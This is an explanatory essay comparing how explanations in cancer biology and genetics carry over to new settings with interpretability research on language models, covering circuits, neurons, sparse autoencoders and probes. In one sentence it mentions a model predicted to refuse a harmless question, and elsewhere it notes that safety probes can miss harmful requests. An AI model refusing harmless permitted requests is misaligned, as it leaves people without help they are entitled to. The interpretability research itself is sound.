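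The group tested this explanation by making melanoma cells produce EGFR and by blocking EGFR in colon cancers. The melanoma cells became resistant to vemurafenib, and the drug became much more effective against the colon cancers, both in dishes and in mice. *EGFR-mediated re-activation of MAPK signaling* (Corcoran, Ebi and colleagues, 2012), published the same month, also reported that EGFR reactivates the chain in colorectal cancer.

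In the trial of 21 patients, tumours with detectable EGFR did no worse on vemurafenib than tumours without it, which fits this explanation less well. But only one patient responded, so the trial provides little evidence about who responds, and the amount of EGFR before treatment may be a poor guide to how active it becomes afterwards.

If the explanation is right, blocking BRAF and EGFR together should help, but the early results were modest. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman et al., 2015) reports only isolated responses among 27 patients with colorectal cancer who received vemurafenib with the EGFR antibody cetuximab.

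Larger trials used a longer-acting BRAF drug, encorafenib. The BEACON trial enrolled 665 patients whose colorectal cancer had progressed after earlier treatment. BREAKWATER enrolled patients not yet treated for advanced cancer, and added chemotherapy to the two targeted drugs, encorafenib and cetuximab. *Encorafenib Plus Cetuximab as a New Standard of Care* (2021) gives the BEACON response rates below, and *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer* (Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues, 2025) gives those for BREAKWATER.

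| Patients with the BRAF mutation | Treatment | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, untreated | Vemurafenib | 48% |
| Colorectal, nearly all treated before | Vemurafenib | 5% |
| Colorectal, treated before (BEACON) | Cetuximab and chemotherapy | 1.8% |
| Colorectal, treated before (BEACON) | Encorafenib and cetuximab | 19.5% |
| Colorectal, treated before (BEACON) | Encorafenib, cetuximab and a MEK blocker | 26.8% |
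| Colorectal, untreated (BREAKWATER) | Standard chemotherapy, with or without another antibody | 40.0% |
| Colorectal, untreated (BREAKWATER) | Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy | 60.9% |

Patients in BEACON's control group also received cetuximab, which blocks EGFR. Blocking EGFR without blocking BRAF did very little, and blocking BRAF alone had done very little in the earlier trial. Blocking both worked in about a fifth of patients, as we would expect if each can make up for the loss of the other. Some of the improvement over the earlier trial may come from encorafenib being a better drug than vemurafenib. Median survival was 9.3 months with the two drugs and 5.9 months in the control group. Adding the MEK blocker raised the response rate but not median survival.

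*Encorafenib, Cetuximab, and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* (2025) reports that this drug combination doubled median survival in the BREAKWATER trial, from 15.1 to 30.3 months. European regulators approved it as a first treatment in 2026 (Pinching, 2026, *Pierre Fabre wins EC approval for Braftovi regimen in BRAFV600E‑mutant mCRC*).

Adding EGFR therefore turned a failed explanation into a useful one, but gaps remain. Four in ten patients in BREAKWATER responded to standard treatment, so the targeted drugs account for only about 21 points of the 60.9 percent response rate. The trial's investigators say nobody knows exactly why adding these drugs to chemotherapy helps. They suggest the two kinds of treatment may kill different cells in the same tumour.

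Cells within a tumour can carry different versions of RAS. In 9 of 16 tumours from the 2015 vemurafenib trial, a sensitive test found RAS mutations, typically in about 0.2 percent of the copies of the gene. The researchers then gave a close relative of vemurafenib to mice carrying a human tumour that was sensitive to it. The tumours shrank and then grew back, and a RAS mutation that had been in less than 0.1 percent of copies was now in more than 40 percent. The effect of blocking BRAF had depended on which version of RAS a cell had.

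### The same deletion in two strains of yeast

Geneticists call this kind of dependence epistasis, meaning that one gene's effect depends on which versions of other genes are present. In *Genotype to Phenotype* (2010), Dowell, Ryan and colleagues measured how common it is by deleting the same set of about 5,100 genes in two strains of baker's yeast, the standard laboratory strain and one other. They found 894 genes that were essential in both strains, 13 that were essential only in the laboratory strain and 44 only in the other.

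About 94 percent of the genes essential in either strain were essential in both. A biologist who had studied only one strain would usually have been right about the other, but could not have told which 57 genes were the exceptions.

The group crossed the strains to find out how many other genes were responsible. If a deletion kills one strain and the other survives because of its version of a single gene, half the offspring that inherit the deletion should also inherit the protective version and live. If survival requires the right versions of two separate genes, only a quarter should live. In most cases, the survival pattern suggested that several genes were involved. A case with a single missing part, like EGFR in colorectal cancer, may therefore be fairly simple.

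### A neuron that seemed to change its meaning

A neural network has the same weights on every prompt, so the equivalent of studying a part in a different strain or tissue is studying it on a different kind of text. An early warning came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers often work out what a neuron does by running many sentences through the network, listing the ones that activate the neuron most, and looking for what they have in common.

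In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron they studied. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but those from another collection had a different, equally obvious theme. Someone who used only one collection would have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

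A thermometer can mislead in a similar way. In a kitchen it reads highest near the oven, and in a garden it reads highest in direct sun. Someone who saw only the kitchen readings might call it an oven detector. Bolukbasi's group explained the illusion similarly. Each collection covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and BERT represents the sentences in a slice in similar ways, so the few that activate a neuron most tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron is doing. The illusion also appeared for combinations of neurons, so single neurons having several roles does not fully explain it.

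A circuit can also depend on the format of the task. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from the AI company DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. They found attention heads that look back from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy its letter. The heads seemed to find the label by its place in the list, such as "third item". But when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, position explained only part of what the heads did. On ordinary questions the third item is always C, so it was hard to tell whether a head tracked position alone or also recognised the letter until the researchers changed the labels.

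### Different circuits, same method

Both results suggest that a new kind of input may need a new explanation. Makou and colleagues' work on repeated sequences makes it possible to tell when one is needed.

They built a case where the input does change which parts matter, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and give the token that followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differed only in their cue could have different right answers.

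In six of the ten models, removing the attention heads after the first layer ruined the copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. An ablation study that used only one cue would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Circuits found with the two cues shared few connections, and the connections specific to one cue did not help with the other.

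Their main experiments tested whether ordinary language models use different methods for rare and common words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. All the words in a prompt were about equally common, and the researchers matched the frequency groups for word length so that frequency was the main difference between them.

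The circuits varied a lot, but mostly for reasons other than word frequency. In the largest model, a pair of circuits found with equally common words shared 38.5 percent of the connections that appeared in either one, while a pair found with words of different frequencies shared 36.6 percent. Changing the frequency therefore altered the circuit only slightly more than running the search again.

Connections that appeared for only one frequency group helped almost as much with the other words as with that group's own. In the largest model, adding them to the connections shared by all the groups raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words used to find them and by 73 points on the other words. In the smallest model, the gain on the other words was 81 percent of the gain on the words used to find them.

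The researchers also found direct evidence of a common mechanism. Almost all the heads that carry out copying (previous-token and induction heads) were in the part shared by every group. When the researchers copied the internal state from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, or the reverse, every model except the smallest gave the source prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time.

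The general explanation, "find the earlier match and copy what came next", covers both rare and common words, but a list of the connections involved applies less widely. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. Someone who had studied only common words would have found the right mechanism but missed some of its connections. The models also reached the answer in later layers when the words were rare, and the researchers don't know why.

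In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", connections carried over to a similar degree, but the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. The group did not look for specialisation among features inside a head or MLP, so it could still exist there.

### How much does the choice of text matter?

In two recent posts, the AI company Goodfire argued that the neurons of language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a model increased its loss by only 2.9 percent. It also reported that most neurons have a single role, and that automatically written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour.

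The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that such findings depend on the texts used to obtain them. People want to interpret models largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so an explanation that works on familiar text may be of little use. The writer proposed testing explanations on gibberish, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The writer also suggested that an explanation should at least help us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

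The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's results would fail on such texts. But an average like 2.9 percent could easily hide a failure, which might be on exactly the kind of text that a safety researcher cares about. If all the texts started with the same loss, and the loss then rose by 2 percent on 99 of every 100 texts and by 92 percent on the other one, the average increase would be 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 92 = 2.9 percent.

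The BERT study supports the post's argument, because the choice of text changed what a neuron appeared to mean. But the post's title goes too far if it means that the dataset alone determines how interpretable a model looks. When Makou's group changed the words but kept the task the same, the mechanism carried over. The method of analysis also mattered a lot in their study, because a looser way of scoring made incomplete circuits look almost perfect.

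### Wrong, or right within limits?

An explanation that fails in a new setting may have been false all along, or it may be true only in a range of settings that nobody stated. For example, mutated BRAF drives the growth of melanomas, so blocking it will shrink many of them. That is still a good explanation, but the early argument for using vemurafenib in colorectal cancer stretched it into the false claim that blocking mutated BRAF will shrink tumours wherever the mutation occurs. There was no evidence that the rest of the cell would respond in the same way.

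Similarly, a label for a BERT neuron based on one collection of sentences may correctly describe which of those sentences activate it most, but be wrong about what the neuron represents. The heads in Chinchilla did use position in the list, but an account based on position alone was incomplete.

Anyone can rescue a failed explanation by narrowing its range afterwards, but the narrower claim may still be wrong. Saying that vemurafenib works "only in melanoma" would have fitted the first two trials, but Hyman's group found a 42 percent response rate in lung cancers with BRAF mutations. A better statement gives a condition, such as "where blocking BRAF does not reactivate the chain through EGFR". Researchers can test a condition in cancers nobody has tried yet, and they can create or remove it to see whether the drug's effect changes.

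### Measuring the range

A researcher can measure a circuit's range by testing it, unchanged, on inputs that differ from the original ones in a known way. The researcher should first check that the full model can still do the task. When Makou's group reversed the copying task by putting the target before the repeated words instead of after them, the model they tested got every answer wrong, which left no behaviour for a circuit to explain.

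The group also tried prompts without the ten extra words in the middle. The table shows the accuracy of circuits found with each kind of prompt in a model with 160 million parameters. The percentages in brackets are the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy on the same prompts.

| | Tested on short prompts | Tested on long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found with short prompts | 82.7% (94% of the model's) | 80.4% (81% of the model's) |
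| Circuit found with long prompts | 88.9% (101% of the model's) | 92.4% (94% of the model's) |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The circuit found with short prompts has similar accuracy on both kinds of prompt, at 82.7 and 80.4 percent. The full model is much more accurate on long prompts, so the circuit misses more of what the model can do there. If the researcher had required beforehand that a circuit keep at least 90 percent of the model's accuracy, this circuit's range would include short prompts but not long ones. The circuit found with long prompts would meet that requirement on both.

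The researcher should set the threshold in advance, to avoid the temptation to choose one that the circuit happens to pass. Repeating the search on the original kind of prompt also helps, because it shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. The researcher should look at the worst prompts as well as the average, since a circuit can keep 90 percent of the model's accuracy and still fail on every prompt of one kind.

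Interventions also need to be tested on new prompts, because a circuit may still reproduce the right answers there while its parts respond differently to being changed. If removing a head breaks a behaviour on one kind of prompt, the researcher can remove it on other kinds too. Where the effect disappears, the next step is to find the smallest difference between the prompts that brings it back. Prahallad's group ran this kind of test in melanoma cells by adding EGFR. In the small transformers with two rules, the difference was a single token at the start of the prompt.

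## What if thousands of parts each contribute a little?

Adding one protein, EGFR, to the explanation of BRAF-driven colorectal cancer led to a better treatment. Adding a single part can improve an explanation this much only if a few parts account for most of the effect. Many human traits depend on thousands of genes that each have a very small effect. Geneticists spent years looking for a short list of important genes before they had enough data to see this.

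### The search for depression genes

Depression is partly inherited. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene that seems likely to matter and check whether one version of it is more common in people with the condition. A famous candidate for depression was SLC6A4, which codes for a protein that transports the chemical messenger serotonin. People with a "short" version of the gene seemed to be at much greater risk, particularly if they had suffered childhood trauma.

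By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for depression, but few groups agreed with each other, according to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*. One reason was that the studies were too small. An analysis of the gene SLC6A4 pooled 39 studies, averaging about 175 patients each, and found a 9 percent difference in the odds of depression. By the review's calculation, a study needs about 9,600 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. False positives were also likely. If researchers test 200 irrelevant genes and accept any result that would arise by chance one time in 20, they should expect about ten false positives.

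In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 genes that appeared most often in this literature, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They fixed their analyses in advance, tried several definitions of depression, and looked for effects that might appear only after childhood abuse or hardship. They found no clear evidence linking any of the 18 to depression. As a group, these genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. Errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result.

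In CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019), Matthew Keller, the project's senior researcher, says that depression is still heritable, but through many variants with tiny effects. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) supports this. It compared 688,808 people who had depression with 4.4 million who didn't, and found associations in 635 regions of the genome. A predictor built from such data explained at most 5.8 percent of the variation in people's underlying tendency to become depressed.

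The candidate genes had looked convincing because they had a plausible mechanism. The 2025 associations were concentrated among the targets of antidepressants, so the biologists were right that brain chemistry matters. But a gene can be important to how the brain works even if its common versions make little difference to who becomes depressed.

### Testing the whole genome

A genome-wide association study looks for genetic differences linked to a trait, without anyone having to guess which genes matter. Researchers examine many places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single nucleotide. For each place, they count how many copies of one version each person has (zero, one or two) and check whether the trait tends to rise or fall with the number of copies.

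With a million such tests, the usual one-in-20 standard would produce about 50,000 false discoveries. Researchers therefore accept only results that would arise by chance less than five times in 100 million, which lowers the expected number to 0.05. A result that passes still doesn't identify a gene. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so the variant researchers measured may only be near the one that matters.

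Height suits this method because it is strongly inherited and easy to measure. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies of 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. Together, these explained about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Geneticists expect all common variants to explain 40 to 50 percent, so the list is nearly complete for this group.

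Most of the effects are tiny. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, estimated from earlier data that a typical variant on the list of significant results changes height by 1.43 millimetres, and a typical variant anywhere in the genome by 0.14 millimetres. They also showed how such effects add up. Suppose 100,000 variants each add 0.15 millimetres per copy, and each becomes only half a percentage point more common. Everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA, so the average person gains 100,000 × 2 × 0.005 = 1,000 height-increasing copies. At 0.15 millimetres each, these make people 15 centimetres taller on average.

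Larger samples kept revealing more variants. Yengo's group found 240 when it reanalysed a 2010 study of about 130,000 people, and 50 times as many in its own full sample. But about 250,000 people were enough to detect the broad groups of genes involved, such as those for skeletal growth. Geneticists learned what kinds of process affect height long before they had a full list of the variants, and they still can't say which genes most of the variants act through.

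### Core genes and all the others

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so many genes affect a trait. The model assumes that only a modest number of "core" genes act on the trait directly. But genes regulate each other through dense networks, so almost any gene active in the relevant tissue is a few steps from a core gene and can slightly affect it. These "peripheral" genes may outnumber the core genes by 100 to one. If there were 100 core genes and 10,000 peripheral ones, and each core gene contributed 20 times as much as each peripheral gene, the core genes would still account for only about 17 percent of the total contribution.

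In schizophrenia, for instance, genes active in many tissues, including the brain, contribute more in total than genes active specifically in the brain, because there are more of them. Genes active only in other tissues contribute little or nothing. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) later turned the idea into a formal model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

For most diseases nobody knows the core genes in advance, which makes the model hard to test. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) therefore examined traits with well-understood biology: the levels of urate (a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood), a growth factor and testosterone. Of ten genes already known to help transport urate through the kidneys, eight were near significant associations. The strongest results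 for the other two traits also fit the known biology. Yet apart from one powerful urate variant, the leading pathways explained only about 10 percent of the inherited variation that the study could measure. The rest came from perhaps 10,000 variants per trait.

That is good evidence for the split between a few understandable genes and many others, but the study didn't test whether the others act through the core genes. The review *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports the objection that the model oversimplifies complex traits and shouldn't lead researchers to look only for core genes. In a response, Boyle (2017) argued that no one can still expect every risk variant to have a simple mechanistic effect. That seems right, but it would be just as true if there were no core genes, a possibility the original paper allows for some diseases.

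The height data count against the most extreme version of the model. Boyle and colleagues had estimated that most stretches of 100,000 nucleotides contain something that affects height. Yengo's group found that thousands of regions, together covering 21 percent of the genome, contained nearly all the effect of common variants in people of European ancestry. Regions chosen around comparable random variants contained only about 27 percent of that effect.

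In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) show how researchers might explain a trait like this anyway. They used an experiment in which other researchers had turned down every active gene in a line of leukaemia cells, one gene per cell, and recorded how the activity of the other genes changed. They combined this with data on people who carry a broken copy of a gene. If turning down a gene in the dish makes a haemoglobin gene less active, people with a broken copy of the first gene should have less haemoglobin in each red blood cell. Of the ten genes with the largest effects in people, seven had a detectable effect on the haemoglobin gene, and all seven effects were in the predicted direction.

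Ota and colleagues thought current data were insufficient for a complete map of which genes control which. They sorted genes into 60 "programs", groups whose activity rises and falls together, and traced how individual genes influence three red blood cell traits through these programs. The cells they used came from the red-cell lineage and did little to explain other blood traits, such as lymphocyte counts. This approach therefore needs new experiments for each type of cell, but it turns a long list of genes into an explanation that a person can follow.

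### When is a short explanation possible?

The number of parts matters less than how unevenly they contribute. Suppose 10,000 parts affect a trait. If they all contribute equally, any 100 of them explain 1 percent of the variation. If instead the second-largest contribution is half the largest, the third is a third of the largest, and so on, the contributions add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.79. The first 100 terms add up to 5.19, so the top 100 parts explain 53 percent. The table also includes a steeper decline, in which the second contribution is a quarter of the largest and the third is a ninth.

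| Size of each contribution | Top 10 explain | Top 100 explain | Top 1,000 explain | Parts needed to explain 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 9,000 |
| One over rank | 30% | 53% | 76% | About 3,760 |
| One over rank squared | 94% | 99% | 99.9% | 6 |

In the last row, someone who studied six parts would understand the trait quite well, even though thousands of others affect it. In the middle row, a researcher would make rapid progress at first and then almost none, because 75 parts explain half the variation but explaining 90 percent takes 50 times as many.

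Height falls somewhere between the first two rows. Boyle and colleagues report that a 2014 study found 697 significant results that explained 16 percent of the variation in height. The 12,111 variants found in 2022 explained 40 percent. The 2014 study therefore had about 6 percent as many variants and explained 40 percent as much of the variation. That second figure would have been 6 percent if every variant contributed equally, and about 71 percent if contributions were proportional to one over rank. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples and the 2014 results were not exactly the largest effects.

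The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku allow a similar estimate for a language model. Keeping only the top tenth of the nodes typically preserved about four fifths of the explained behaviour, much as in the middle row. But with around 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700, and a tenth of those is still about 470, not counting the error nodes.

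### Predicting height without explaining it

Even when nobody can explain a trait, its genetics can still predict it. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant and *w* is its estimated effect per copy. If three variants have effects of 1.4, −0.8 and 0.3 millimetres, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 2.8 − 0.8 = 2 millimetres above the baseline.

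The best score from Yengo's group used about 1.1 million variants and accounted for 45 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. The average height of a person's parents accounted for 44 percent, though it doesn't explain how bones grow. The score adds information because it can differ between siblings, and combining it with the parents' height raised the figure to 55 percent. But calculating the score requires no knowledge of what any of the variants do.

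Scores also lose accuracy in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people who supplied the data. The 12,111 variants that explained 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry explained only about 10 percent among people of mostly African ancestry. Yengo and colleagues estimate that up to 84 percent of this loss comes from differences in how common the variants are and in which variants people inherit together. The biology of height is probably much the same in both groups, but a variant that is reliably inherited with the real cause in one population may often occur without it in another.

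Other traits show similar losses. In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, which covers 52 traits, scores based on Europeans kept 24 percent of their predictive power in people of African ancestry, 37 percent in people of East Asian ancestry and 51 percent in people of South Asian ancestry. Scores for behavioural and social traits lost more than scores for more biological traits. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, a recent review, cites drops of about 80 percent in African-ancestry groups.

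Knowing when a score will fail for a particular person is harder. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* reports that accuracy falls steadily with genetic distance from the people used to build the score, with an average correlation of −0.95. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, point out that this earlier work measured how uncertain a prediction should be in theory. When they compared predictions with people's actual traits, genetic distance explained only about half a percent of the variation in the size of the errors for height, roughly as much as a measure of neighbourhood deprivation did.

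Scores for some traits also carried over much worse than others. For white blood cell counts, accuracy fell almost to zero even in groups genetically quite close to the original sample. When the researchers re-estimated the effects in such a group, 32 percent of the variants in the score for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, seemed to push the count in the opposite direction. For triglycerides, a type of blood fat, the figure was 10 percent. Both scores had worked well in the original sample, so their accuracy there could not have predicted this difference.

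### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models also seem to spread some tasks across many small parts. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that several models use for simple sums. Each important neuron followed a crude rule, detecting some pattern in the numbers and raising the scores of the answers that fit it. For 37 + 45, for example, one neuron might raise the score of every answer from 80 to 89, and another the score of every answer that ends in 2. Neither neuron can do the sum alone, but 82 is the only answer whose score they both raise. The researchers found that many such rules together explained most of the models' accuracy. They called this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side rather than as steps in a procedure.

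Many small contributions add up here, much as they do for height, but the rules fell into a few types, such as rules about the range of a number. A person can therefore describe them without listing every neuron. Ota and colleagues similarly grouped genes into programs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) then found an even shorter description in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models, including some of the same ones, and found that each represents numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs. The circles let the model add numbers by adding angles, much as the small network did on its 113-hour clock. Changing the activity along the helix changed the answers as this account predicts, although they couldn't isolate how the neurons combine the two angles.

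The two accounts may describe the same computation. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, all numbers ending in 2 share the same point, so a neuron that responds to that point would seem to follow a rule about final digits. If so, arithmetic looked like a collection of separate rules only because the researchers were examining it one neuron at a time. Lindsey and colleagues describe addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku as one route for the approximate size and another for the last digit, which is also much shorter than a list of neurons. These examples don't show that every diffuse behaviour has a short description. Arithmetic has exact regularities that mathematicians already understood, and there may be nothing comparable for judging whether a joke is offensive.

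### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Sparse autoencoders don't reproduce a model's activity perfectly, and the part they miss could contain many small features. Geneticists had a similar problem in the early years of genome-wide studies, when the statistically significant variants explained only a small part of the inherited variation. They called the gap "missing heritability". Most of it came from more variants of the same kind, with effects too small for the early studies to detect. Geneticists later found many of these variants by using larger samples.

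If the same were true of sparse autoencoders, larger ones should steadily reduce the reconstruction error. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) tested this by trying to predict the error from a weighted sum of the model's original activity, which worked for about half of it. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. Larger autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

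So at least part of the gap seems to differ in kind from missing heritability, and adding more features may not be enough to close it. The substitute behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs is consistent with this, since it left a sizeable error even with 30 million features. Engels and colleagues shrank the stubborn half by using information from earlier layers, so some of it may come from the autoencoder's design rather than from something researchers could never interpret.

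### The case for working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should stop trying to explain neural networks from their parts. They describe networks as complex systems with countless weak connections, which scientists usually study from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air. If a paragraph could capture what a modern model's terabytes of weights do, the model wouldn't need to be so large. A short explanation must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter in safety work.

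Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's record, describing the returns so far as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so those maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.

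An older and stronger argument holds that the exact behavior of some systems can't be predicted without simulating every step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but ecologists usually can't do the same for a forest. If a large model interacting with the world is more like the forest, the only way to learn exactly what it will do is to run it. On this view, simplified models can still make reliable predictions, but only rough ones, such as whether a quantity will go up or down.

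These arguments are convincing against the hope of a complete explanation that one person could understand, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. Nobody has a short account of everything that affects height or urate, but biologists can still explain how the kidneys transport urate. Also, by running a model, researchers learn only about the inputs they think of trying. The attribution graph for the spelled-out word "bomb" was useful because it led researchers to predict that the model would refuse a particular harmless question, which they could then test by running the model.

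The comparison with weather has limited use. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its molecules are nearly interchangeable, so their differences average out. Genes and attention heads are not interchangeable. Biologists would learn little about haemoglobin from the average activity of all genes. They learned more from Ota's 60 programs, which are larger than genes but are still parts with different functions. Representation engineering is also closer to circuit research than the argument implies, since a pattern across many neurons that represents honesty is what interpretability researchers would call a feature.

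In biology, unusual cases can have the shortest explanations, which also casts doubt on the claim that short explanations fail mainly on such cases. Ordinary differences in height come from thousands of variants, but extreme shortness can come from a single mutation. Yengo and colleagues found that the common variants tended to cluster near genes on a list of 462 in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. Boyle and colleagues describe something similar in schizophrenia, where rare mutations with large effects point clearly to genes active at the connections between brain cells, while common variants don't point as clearly to any group of genes. Perhaps some rare failures of language models also have simple causes, but nobody has surveyed enough of them to know.

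Association studies can also lead to a treatment without explaining the whole trait, as happened with BCL11A and sickle cell disease. It helped that this one gene strongly controls fetal haemoglobin. Researchers have so far used the 635 regions associated with depression to identify existing drugs that might be worth trying, which is useful but much further from a treatment.

### Probes and polygenic scores

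A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, researchers run the model on requests labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. The usual kind, a linear probe, has the same formula as a polygenic score, with activations in place of variants, and it can work well without anyone knowing why.

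Hendrycks and Hiscott note that, in tests before Google DeepMind decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, the autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful intent than a linear probe, a simple baseline. One possible reason is that a predictor that uses only the parts researchers have identified loses whatever information the other parts carry. Among genetic scores for height, the one that used 1.1 million variants explained 45 percent of the variation, while the one restricted to the 12,111 significant variants explained 40 percent.

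A probe can also fail for the same reason as a polygenic score. If most of the harmful requests in its training data are rude, it may learn to detect rudeness and then miss a polite request for help with a weapon. But when Google DeepMind's researchers tested their detectors on kinds of prompt absent from the training data, the linear probe still did better than the detectors that used recognisable features. So using such features doesn't guarantee that a detector will work in new settings, at least on this task.

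Geneticists can't test a polygenic score for height by changing thousands of variants in a person, but researchers can easily test a probe by pushing a model's activity in the direction the probe has found. If the model then refuses more requests, that direction affects its behaviour. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the model carries but doesn't use. Representation engineering relies on such interventions, which can control a model without explaining it. To explain the refusals, researchers would still have to find out which earlier parts produce the activity and which later parts respond to it, much as biologists had to trace the link from a variant near BCL11A to the haemoglobin in a patient's blood.

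## Are genes, neurons or learned features the right parts?

A polygenic score or a probe can predict well even if nobody has chosen the right parts, because it only adds up its inputs. An explanation needs parts whose functions a person can describe. Biologists based their explanations on the gene, which they redefined several times.

### How the gene changed

In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum reported experiments on a bread mould that needs little more than sugar, salts and one vitamin, because it makes everything else itself. They damaged its genes with X-rays and looked for strains that could no longer grow without an extra nutrient. One strain needed vitamin B6. When they crossed it with normal mould, the offspring inherited the need in the pattern expected from a fault in one gene. Beadle and Tatum inferred that a gene controls a single chemical reaction. Enzymes carry out these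 reactions, so geneticists later summed up the idea as "one gene, one enzyme".

The idea was productive because it let geneticists work out the order of reactions. The mould makes ornithine, turns it into citrulline, and turns that into the amino acid arginine. A strain that grows with added citrulline but not with added ornithine must lack the enzyme for the step between them.

The slogan soon needed correcting. Haemoglobin contains two kinds of protein chain, which come from separate genes, and some genes produce RNA that the cell uses directly instead of translating it into protein. In 1977 biologists discovered splicing. Many genes contain stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy before making the protein, and the cell can often join the remaining pieces in more than one way. The fruit fly gene Dscam1 has four sets of interchangeable pieces, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members. Each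 finished RNA contains one piece from each set, so this gene could specify 38,016 proteins.

Regulatory DNA made it hard to say where a gene ends. The lac operator codes for no protein, but a defect in it leaves three genes switched on. An enhancer that controls Sonic hedgehog in developing limbs lies about a million nucleotides from that gene, inside another one, and a mutation in the enhancer can give a child extra fingers.

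Many genes also affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. People with phenylketonuria lack a working enzyme for processing the amino acid phenylalanine. Without treatment, they can develop intellectual disability, unusually fair skin and a musty smell, all because the enzyme's one function is missing. In ducks, an enzyme that processes lactate also serves as a building material for the lens of the eye, so that protein has two functions. Biologists couldn't distinguish these cases from a list of affected traits, so they had to find out what each protein does.

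The earlier results survived all of these revisions. A mould with a broken enzyme gene still fails at the same step, and a stretch of DNA still determines the order of amino acids in a chain. But geneticists had to give up the assumption that mutation, recombination and function all had the same unit. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer, who studied a virus that infects bacteria, showed that mutation and recombination act on pieces of DNA far smaller than the stretch that does one job.

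### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons were the obvious first candidates for the parts of a network, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, and a small example shows how it could work.

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction on a flat sheet, 120 degrees from the other two:

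A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

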